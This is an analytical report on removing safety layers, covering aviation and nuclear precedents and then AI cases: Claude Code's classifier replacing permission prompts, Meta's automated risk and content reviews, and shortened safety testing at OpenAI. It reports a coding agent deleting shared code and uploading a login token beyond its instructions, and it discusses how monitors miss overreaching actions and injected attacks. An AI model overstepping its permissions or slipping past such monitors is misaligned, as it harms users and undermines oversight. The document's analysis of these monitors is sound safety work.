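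Jet engines weakened the case for that limit. They proved about ten times as reliable as the large piston engines of the 1950s, according to *Turbine Pilot*, a column from the US pilots' association AOPA. If each engine fails a tenth as often, two engines fail independently on the same flight about a hundredth as often.

The FAA still relaxed its limits on twin-engine airplanes slowly. In the Caribbean in 1977, it allowed some to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport, then raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). That 2007 rule also made longer diversions possible.

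To approve a type of aircraft for these flights, the FAA looks at how often the type's engines shut down in flight. Its rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, limits the rate to 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute diversions, 0.02 (one per 50,000 engine-hours) for 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. A type approved for 120 minutes with a rate above 0.02 also needs a list of corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

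Under the standard method, the world's fleet of that aircraft and engine must first accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, we would expect five shutdowns in that time. A count of five is consistent with a true rate from about a third of that to more than twice it, so this evidence is far from proof, but it is much more informative than Tesla's first 380,000 driverless miles.

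The FAA approves each airline separately, because a good engine can fail if an airline maintains it badly. An airline originally needed 12 months' experience with the aircraft and engine before it could fly 120-minute routes, and another 12 months on those routes before it could fly 180-minute ones. The FAA later accepted other evidence instead, such as experience with a related engine or simulated ETOPS flights. According to FAA guidance, most later approvals used this faster route, so the experience requirement became less strict than the original rules suggest.

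### Why common causes matter more than bad luck

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a formula for the chance of losing both engines independently in EASA's *AMC 20-6 rev. 2*:

chance per flight-hour = 2 × C × (T − t) × M × t / T

T is the length of the flight in hours, and t is the length of the diversion. C is the shutdown rate in cruise, which EASA puts at half the overall rate. M is the shutdown rate for the remaining engine, which EASA puts at twice the overall rate because that engine has to work harder. The formula has a factor of 2 because either engine can fail first.

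If the overall rate is one shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours, the cruise rate is one per 100,000. On an eight-hour flight with a three-hour diversion, the chance that one of the two engines fails in the five hours before the diversion is then 1 in 10,000. The other engine's rate is one per 25,000 hours, so its chance of failing during the diversion is about 1 in 8,300. Both engines fail on about one flight in 83 million, or 1.5 times per billion flight-hours. EASA's target for diversions of up to 180 minutes is no more than 3 per billion.

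For a two-hour diversion, the same formula gives 7.5 per billion at the FAA's looser limit of 0.05, which is above EASA's target, and 1.2 per billion at 0.02. This shows why the FAA wanted corrective actions from manufacturers whose engines met only the looser limit.

These results assume that the two engines fail independently. If one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine, such as contaminated fuel, the aircraft loses both engines on one flight in 10 million, about eight times as often as by coincidence. A third or fourth engine would help little if it used the same fuel. EASA notes that accidents involving the engines have mostly come from things like common causes, human error and engines breaking apart, rather than independent failures.

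The FAA tries to keep one maintenance mistake from affecting both engines. Airlines have to avoid scheduling the same work, such as replacing an oil filter, on both engines during one visit. If they can't avoid it, they must use different mechanics or have a second qualified person directly supervise the work. They also have to check that the repair worked before the aircraft flies beyond the normal limit. Topping up oil doesn't count as maintenance under these rules, but FAA guidance encourages airlines to use a different person for each engine there too, because mistakes with fluids have caused shutdowns and diversions.

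A long diversion is also dangerous if the problem is a fire or a loss of cabin pressure. Twin-engine aircraft on these routes need at least three independent electrical generators and cargo-fire suppression that lasts for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. Extra engines provide little protection against fire or pressure loss. Of 73 cases in which one manufacturer's aircraft lost cabin pressure in cruise between 1980 and 2000, 33 involved aircraft with more than two engines. The work done to justify removing engines therefore also revealed weaknesses in three- and four-engine aircraft, and in 2007 the FAA extended many of the ETOPS requirements to those carrying passengers on very remote routes.

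### How an airline can lose its approval

Monitoring continues after approval. Airlines must report an engine shutdown, an unexplained change in thrust or a failure of another important system within 96 hours, even if it was on a short flight. They also track their shutdown rate over the previous 12 months. If that rate exceeds 0.03, an airline approved for 180 minutes must investigate and send the FAA its findings within 30 days.

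Exceeding these limits is a reason to investigate but doesn't automatically end an approval. Three twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 24,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown, which could easily be bad luck, would put their rate at 0.042 per 1,000 engine-hours. If the FAA finds that the airline's maintenance or operating practices are to blame, it can reduce how far the airline may fly from an airport.

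The FAA also monitors the engine shutdown rate of the world fleet. If an aircraft type exceeds its target rate, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the type's approval for ETOPS flights.

ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level, according to the FAA. Engines were improving anyway, so the rules may explain only part of the drop. But airlines had a strong incentive to prevent shutdowns, since they could lose their most direct routes if their record got worse.

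### Changes to nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to approve many changes to a licensed nuclear plant. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how an operator can justify a change partly by calculating its effect on risk. It sets out five principles:

1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the operator is requesting an exemption.
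2. It is consistent with defence in depth, which means having several successive layers of protection.
3. It leaves sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

The main measure of risk is core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage a reactor's fuel. The NRC compares the calculated increase with these thresholds:

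| Increase per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, normally without requiring the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The thresholds for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter. The NRC treats all these numbers as approximate and reviews requests near a threshold more closely.

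Nobody can check such small increases in risk against experience. If 100 reactors each added an accident risk of one in a million per year, there would be one extra accident every 10,000 years on average. Operators can measure how often pumps and valves fail, but they need a model to turn those rates into a core-damage frequency. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 shows how wrong a calculation can be. The NRC makes operators responsible for justifying their methods and data, and it expects the model to match the plant as it actually runs.

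The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects operators to preserve defence in depth even when the calculated risk is tiny, because the risk model may have missed something. Suppose an operator wants to retire a backup generator and calculates that this would raise the chance of core damage by 1 in 2,000,000 per year. The model has left out a flood that would disable the other generators but not this one, which stands on higher ground. Without it, the flood would damage the core about once in 100,000 years. The true increase in risk is then about 20 times the calculated one, and too large for the NRC to normally consider the operator's request.

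The guide lists seven considerations for judging this. An operator should keep a reasonable balance among the layers, preserve redundancy and diversity, and protect against common-cause failures and human error. It should also keep multiple barriers against the release of radioactive material and continue to meet the intent of the plant's design criteria. Finally, it should avoid relying too heavily on procedures, such as inspections or manual actions, to make up for weaker equipment. Tesla and Uber both made their cars more dependent on an attentive person, which is the kind of substitution the NRC would want an operator to justify.

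The NRC also looks at the cumulative effect of changes. Ten changes that each add 0.9 in a million to the risk would all fall below the lowest threshold, but together they would add 9 in a million. Uber seems to have had no comparable check when it weakened several safety layers in its test cars one after another.

The NRC acknowledges that it could, in theory, let operators remove any measure that isn't needed for adequate protection and whose benefits don't justify its cost. It chose a stricter policy because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep emerging. As a result, some plants are probably paying for layers that add little safety.

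Regulatory Guide 1.174 doesn't cover changes that operators can make without the NRC's approval. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency endorsed a new method that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wrote for evaluating plant changes.

### Dropping the flight engineer

Many early jets had two pilots and a flight engineer, who helped manage the aircraft's systems and watch for other traffic. In August 1980 the FAA certified a new jet, the DC-9-80, to fly with only the two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a US pilots' union, objected strongly, and President Reagan appointed a task force to review the decision within 120 days.

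The task force had a great deal of experience to draw on, because airlines had been flying jets with two-person crews since the mid-1960s. Those aircraft had made more than 19 million departures. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, compared accident rates on US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980:

| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
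|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight-hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight-hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look better in the first three rows and worse in the last. The large difference in the first row came mostly from the Boeing 747, on which turbulence had injured people. A smaller crew would hardly have prevented those injuries. The task force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports. It concluded that the two groups had "statistically indistinguishable safety records".

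That is a fair summary, but it doesn't show that the two crew sizes were equally safe. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could plausibly have been from about half the three-person rate to 40% above it. These data don't support McLucas and colleagues' judgment that two-person crews were "at least as safe".

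Boeing claimed that its data showed two-person crews were safer, but the task force rejected the claim because nothing showed that crew size had caused the difference. An FAA study had also found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews after excluding accidents that the crew could not have contributed to. When the task force applied the same criteria more consistently, it excluded another 50 accidents and the difference disappeared.

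The most direct evidence about the third crew member came from near-collisions. In reports from three-person crews that saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third crew member saw it first 37% of the time. Three people who are equally good at spotting aircraft would each be first about 33% of the time, so the 37% figure alone is not a strong argument for a flight engineer. The flight engineer's contribution depends on how often both pilots would have missed the other aircraft, which the reports couldn't show.

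Some evidence did favour the larger crew. Two-person crews appeared to report significantly more cases of straying from their assigned altitude. The task force gave this little weight because reporting was voluntary and the database didn't record crew size, which staff had to infer from the written accounts. Accident investigators hadn't examined crew size as a possible cause either.

The task force also examined cockpit automation and pilot workload tests, flew in the cockpit on dozens of flights, and held ten days of public hearings. It concluded that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80, and potentially the Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310, which were still in development. The decision was reasonable, since a long record showed no clear sign of harm and the new cockpits automated more of the work. But the evidence was considerably weaker than for ETOPS.

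### From two pilots to one

International rules still require at least two pilots on a large commercial aircraft, according to *Single-pilot airline operations*. One proposal would leave a single pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests.

ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says the union accepted two-person crews only after rigorous testing had proved them safe, and argues that going below two would be an unacceptable risk. The union's members have jobs at stake, but removing the second pilot is a different kind of change from removing the flight engineer, which left two people who could fly the aircraft. A pilot alone in the cockpit has nobody there to notice a mistake or take over immediately.

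Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot suddenly becomes unable to fly once in a million flight-hours. If airlines made 10,000 flights a day with one pilot alone for four hours on each, this would happen to a lone pilot about every 25 days. The autopilot would usually keep the aircraft flying, so most of these events might be harmless. The danger would depend on how quickly the resting pilot found out and returned to the controls, and whether anything else went wrong in the meantime.

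Airlines could measure some of this in simulators. They could also count how often the second pilot catches a mistake during cruise. But they have no equivalent of the 19 million departures that the 1981 task force could study, because the rules have kept large airliners from flying this way.

### What made the decisions testable

Engine shutdowns are common enough to count, and they rarely hurt anyone. At a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, a twin-engine plane has one about every 6,200 eight-hour flights, according to Defense Daily. Regulators could therefore learn a lot about a rare disaster by counting a much more frequent, less serious event. The equivalent for Tesla would be counting how often its cameras lose track of a vehicle that radar can still detect.

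In all three cases, an authority could also refuse the removal of the layer, which NHTSA can't do with a new car's sensors. But the power to refuse is not enough on its own, since the FAA had it and still approved the 737 MAX.

Making changes in steps limited the harm from a wrong decision. When the FAA first let twin-engine planes fly 75 minutes from an airport, it added only 15 minutes to the longest diversion. If engines had failed more often than expected, the agency could have found out before any of these planes were three hours from land. The NRC gets some of the same benefit by allowing only small increases in risk. Airlines had also flown smaller jets with two-person crews for about 15 years before the dispute over the new aircraft.

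Removing a safety layer in steps is useful only if somebody keeps measuring after each step. ETOPS had the strongest monitoring because airlines had to report engine shutdowns and the FAA could shorten their routes in response. Monitoring was weakest for the decision to remove the flight engineer, since the incident reports didn't record how many people were in the cockpit.

These cases don't prove that the same process would work elsewhere. They are well-known decisions that mostly turned out well, and regulators may have followed similar steps in other cases and reached the wrong conclusion.

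### Software that keeps changing

Engines and reactors may be poor models for learned software because they change slowly, while the software can change with every update. EASA considers the reliability of a new engine type stable after about 100,000 engine-hours, or 50,000 for a modified version of an existing engine. It also normally asks for 12 months of service. A company that updates its driving software every month would never have a 12-month record for any version.

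How much this matters depends on the size of the fleet and whether the company is counting injury crashes or deaths. If 1,300 robotaxis each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 5.7 million miles in about a month. By the rule of three, driving that far without an injury crash would be enough to rule out a higher injury crash rate than human drivers have. Covering the 250 million miles needed to do the same for deaths would take about three and a half years, by which time the company would have replaced the software dozens of times.

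Some of the old evidence should still apply after an update, just as EASA asks for less experience with a modified engine than with a new one. But engineers can see which parts of an engine have changed. It is much harder to tell which situations a retrained neural network will handle differently, and an update that improves driving in rain could make it worse in low sun. A bad update can also give every car in the fleet the same fault within days.

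Aviation has partly addressed the problem of systems changing after they are approved. An ETOPS approval applies to a specified configuration of the aircraft and its engines, so an airline can't freely swap in different parts and keep relying on the approval. In 1981, McLucas and colleagues recommended that the FAA develop procedures for certifying cockpit software and monitoring changes to it.

Regulators have also approved new engines before they had any service record. The FAA introduced this option with the Boeing 777. In EASA's version, the manufacturer runs an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and three long diversions with its rotors deliberately out of balance, then takes it apart to look for damage. The manufacturer must also track problems for at least the first 100,000 engine-hours in service. This is closer to what a software company would need, because the company can repeat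 a set of tests for every update. But engineers know to test for vibration because it damages engines, whereas they may not know which situations will make learned software fail.

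## Which human checks are being removed from AI systems, and on what evidence?

Software is taking over checks that people used to make on coding agents, new products and social media posts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published the best evidence for this change. In its tests, people approving a coding agent's commands missed most of the dangerous ones, and an automated check missed far fewer. Meta has published some favourable test results for AI content moderation, but it gave no error rates when it described how AI now reviews its new products for risk. The evidence is weakest for OpenAI's shorter safety testing in 2025, which insiders attributed to competition.

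### Permission prompts for coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. The prompts were meant to stop mistakes like those in the company's internal incident log. In one incident, the agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

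Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that reviewing every command becomes "the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. People also develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by August the figure was 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

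A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. Users also don't approve everything, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic had to test users to find out whether they catch dangerous commands.

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a program that allows or blocks the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without a check, but riskier actions, such as most commands, go to the classifier. In March the classifier was itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. It makes a quick first pass that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After a block,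 the agent usually looks for a safer method. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back the manual prompts.

Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data outside missed (1,000 synthetic actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

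The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With only about nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Auto mode was optional at that stage, and Anthropic wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action.

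The company made auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August, a week after publishing a larger test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

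Anthropic also reported how often each check caught what the other missed, which is needed to judge what a redundant layer adds. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

| Check | Dangerous commands missed out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 910 |
| Auto mode alone | 116 |
| Both | 110 |

If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer, probably because some commands looked harmless to both people and software. Keeping these testers as a second layer behind auto mode would have cut the misses by only 5%.

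The testers had no code of their own to lose, so a developer working on a company's live database would probably be more careful. But even people who caught half of the dangerous commands would miss about 526, compared with 116 for auto mode. This supports using the classifier more strongly than it supports removing human review. If a careful developer would catch half of what auto mode misses, removing that developer doubles the number of misses from 58 to 116. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

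The evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rates across all sessions also depend on how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, for example, auto mode would be slightly worse, with serious harm in 72 sessions per million compared with 63 for manual approval. Users also choose their mode, and they may choose differently for risky work.

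Outside testers looked at deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks in the second round were new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising the test. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested with auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds.

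### Risk reviews at Meta

Until 2025, Meta's staff reviewed almost every new feature for risks such as privacy violations and harm to children, and a feature couldn't launch without their approval. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must confirm it has met. Human review is no longer the default, but a person may still review a project if it involves new risks or its team wants more feedback.

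The old reviews were slow, and experts could spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review started. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would audit the results. Internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained show that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. He said some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". EPIC, a US privacy group, adds in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that reviewers need to understand who will use a product and whom it will affect, as well as how it works. An automated reviewer that relies on a questionnaire depends on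 answers from the people it is supposed to check. If an engineer doesn't think of a risk and leaves it out, the AI may miss it too. A human reviewer could also miss it, but might ask a question that isn't on the form.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, the executive in charge, said technology could now handle routine work. By March 2026 Meta wanted manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) says that in most cases AI makes a first pass and experts check its accuracy. This seems to involve people more than the instant decisions in the 2025 documents did, so either the process changed or the two accounts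 describe different parts of it.

Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rates for the AI or for the people it replaced. Meta could have measured both before the switch by having people and the AI review the same proposals separately, then checking which problems each missed. Audits after the switch are useful, but they need to be large. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. If it automates 18,000 of them and auditors find no serious mistakes in a random sample of 300, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1%, or 180 launches a year.

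Little is known about the results of automating Meta's risk reviews. Technical and security incidents across Meta rose by 40% as the company handed more work to AI, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, but that figure isn't specific to products that AI had reviewed. Hackers also took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to change the accounts' email addresses, according to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*. A risk review should catch a flaw like that, but human reviewers miss flaws too, so one failure doesn't show that automation made the reviews worse.

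### Content moderation and insurance claims

Meta also pays people, many of them employed by contractors, to decide whether posts and advertisements break its rules. In March 2026 it announced that AI would take over much of this work, but promised to deploy the new systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods (Meta, 2026). In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. The work is also unpleasant, and Meta says AI can take on repetitive reviews of graphic content.

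*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by June, Meta said AI was doing half of its content review. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, relaying a Financial Times report, says the share would pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year and that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason. It says its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. One insider said the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that such a fast change needs more oversight.

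Both could be right, because 13% fewer errors still means 87 for every 100 that people made. Errors could also fall overall but rise for some users. For example, satirists could lose more posts if the AI is much better than people at spotting scams but worse at recognising satire. Meta would need to publish results by type of content and by language to show whether this is happening.

Appeals are the safety layer for people wronged by the first decision. In March, Meta said people would continue to play "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that often the only way to challenge a mistaken ban was through more AI. Meta's statement doesn't necessarily mean that a person reviews every appeal, but users could easily have read it that way. If similar models are used for both the first decision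 and the appeal, they may repeat the mistake.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* introduced worldwide figures on the precision of its enforcement. These provide a baseline from before most of the switch, so it should be possible to check whether wrongful removals have become more common. But precision doesn't measure how many harmful posts moderators miss, and in 2026 Meta began publishing these reports only twice a year.

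In health insurance, a company can keep a human check that does very little. A lawsuit against the US insurer Cigna cites reporting that its doctors used a program called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna calls the lawsuit baseless and says that PxDx doesn't use AI and applies to only a small subset of claims, according to Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*. If the 1.2-second figure is right, removing the doctors would have made little difference to patients, but giving them time to read the claims might have made a large one.

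Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review denials of advance approval for treatment when clinical issues are involved, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*. The pledge will protect patients only if the reviewers have time to disagree. Appeals are a weak substitute because patients rarely file them. In 2023, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims on the US government's insurance marketplace, and insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials. The error rate among all denials could be much lower, since patients probably appeal when they have a strong case, but with so few appeals an insurer could make many mistakes without hearing about them.

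### Shortened safety testing

Before a model is released, developers and outside specialists test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. These tests can delay a release or lead the developer to add protections. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for these tests to days, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had only days to examine the o3 model and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

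All these articles rely on the same Financial Times report and describe OpenAI's practice in early 2025, which may have changed since. Shorter testing isn't always worse, because developers can automate tests and run many at once, so the problems testers no longer have time to find matter more than the number of days.

Suppose testers would take two days on average to find an easy problem and 30 to find a hard one, with the same chance of success each day. In a week they would find 97% of the easy problems but only 21% of the hard ones. In six months they would find nearly all of both. A developer who judged short tests by the number of problems found in the first week could overrate them, because that count would leave out most of the hard problems. A better check would be to see which serious problems testers found only after the first week in earlier models that had long tests. OpenAI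 could have done this with GPT-4 before shortening the tests.

### How far the comparison with cars goes

Tesla's radar helped engineers find the camera's mistakes, and new cars couldn't supply those comparisons once Tesla stopped fitting it. Human reviewers provide similar information about AI systems. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its moderation models partly on people's past decisions in appeals. Meta will have fewer new decisions to train on as people do less of the work. Anthropic collected its 52 overreaching actions from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it later. Auto mode is now the default inside the company too, so its employees will refuse fewer actions. Both companies could keep collecting this information by having people carefully review a random sample.

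Human monitors also become less attentive after long stretches without trouble, whether they are approving commands or riding in a robotaxi. AI developers can measure this more easily than carmakers can. Anthropic showed people a fake dangerous command without running it, whereas nobody could ethically test drivers by sending their cars towards real pedestrians. Anthropic also tested the old and new checks on the same commands. Tesla has never published a similar comparison of its cars with and without radar.

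Harm from an AI agent is harder to count than harm from a car. A car can automatically report a crash that sets off an airbag, but a leaked password may go unnoticed for months. Whether an action is harmful can also depend on what the user wanted, since deleting a folder may be a disaster or what they asked for. Serious cases are rare among routine commands, which is why Anthropic had only 52 real ones to test in March. There is also no obvious equivalent of a mile, since one agent may run thousands of harmless commands in a session while another does lasting damage with its first.

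Auto mode uses one Claude model to check another, whereas a camera and a radar work on different physical principles. The two models may share blind spots, so the classifier could miss a mistake for the same reason that the agent made it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The agent appears to make the same mistake when it goes beyond what the user asked for.

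The classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions but only 5.7% of the synthetic data thefts. Blind spots shared by the agent and the classifier would produce this gap, but so would real cases that are more ambiguous. Anthropic could test which explanation is more likely by running the same 52 actions through a monitor built on another company's model. If that monitor caught most of what Claude missed without raising many more false alarms, shared blind spots would be the more likely cause. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier gives it some independence, but the two models may still interpret the user's words in the same way.

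Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about radar. The 17% miss rate came from a classifier using Sonnet 4.6, and by July outside testers were examining Claude Opus 5 as the agent. A newer agent might overreach less often but in ways that are harder to spot. The Decoder reports that Meta recently told staff to switch its moderation from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta's claim of 13% fewer errors may therefore partly describe a model it is replacing.

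Companies may also rely on evidence gathered from a different use. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, and noted that its published data covered only Claude Code. The company says it used those findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. But an agent that sends emails or books travel can make different mistakes from one that writes code, so the 89% catch rate may not apply to those uses.

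## What evidence should be required before a layer is removed?

A company that wants to remove a safety layer should have to show what the layer catches that the other layers miss, and decide in advance what would make it restore the layer. Existing rules rarely require either. At most, they require the company to show that the changed system is still safe enough overall, and a system can pass that test while being several times as dangerous as before.

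### What existing rules require

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars and trucks. Companies that follow it make a safety case for a particular use in a particular environment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The safety case must cover topics such as risk analysis, testing and the product's life cycle, but the standard sets no pass mark, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*.

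UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* reports that the third edition also defines one kind of safety performance indicator more precisely. These indicators measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the product is in use. A robotaxi company that dropped lidar would have to rewrite any part of its argument that relied on lidar, and it could use an indicator to track how often the cameras lost sight of a vehicle. But the company would set its own limit on how often this could happen. UL 4600 wouldn't have applied to Tesla's removal of radar, because those cars need a supervising driver.

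On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two versions because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a car. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for countries such as the US, Canada and China, and is not binding until a country writes it into its own law.

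Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. A UN official expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The rules require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) says the manufacturer must support this claim with simulation, track tests and road tests. The manufacturer must also pass audits of how it manages safety, report critical events and submit safety data every year. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than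 on fixed tests.

UN vehicle regulations usually require a manufacturer to tell the approval authority about changes to an approved vehicle, and the authority can ask for new tests. A company that removed lidar from an approved robotaxi would therefore probably have to justify the change. But it would only have to show that the car was still as safe as a careful driver, not how much the lidar had contributed to safety. If a robotaxi crashed a tenth as often as a careful driver and removing lidar tripled its crash rate, it would still crash less often than the driver, so it could meet the requirement.

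These rules do not cover driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 171, covers systems in which the driver remains responsible and must watch the road constantly. Its text, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, includes a section on modifying an approved system.

In the US, a company can still remove a sensor without anyone's approval. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides how much of the UN template to adopt. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency withdrew AV STEP, its proposed programme for evaluating automated vehicles, two days after the UN vote. It is now preparing voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. China, by contrast,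 has a mandatory standard for automated driving that applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising self-driving vehicles, licensing operators and monitoring the vehicles in use. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements, but the government still has to write much of the detail in secondary legislation. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation under the Act, so they could respond if a company removed a safety layer. Whether the company would need permission first depends on the detailed rules.

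The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the removal of a human check. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for hiring staff or scoring borrowers. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them and override or stop them, and must monitor their performance after sale. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

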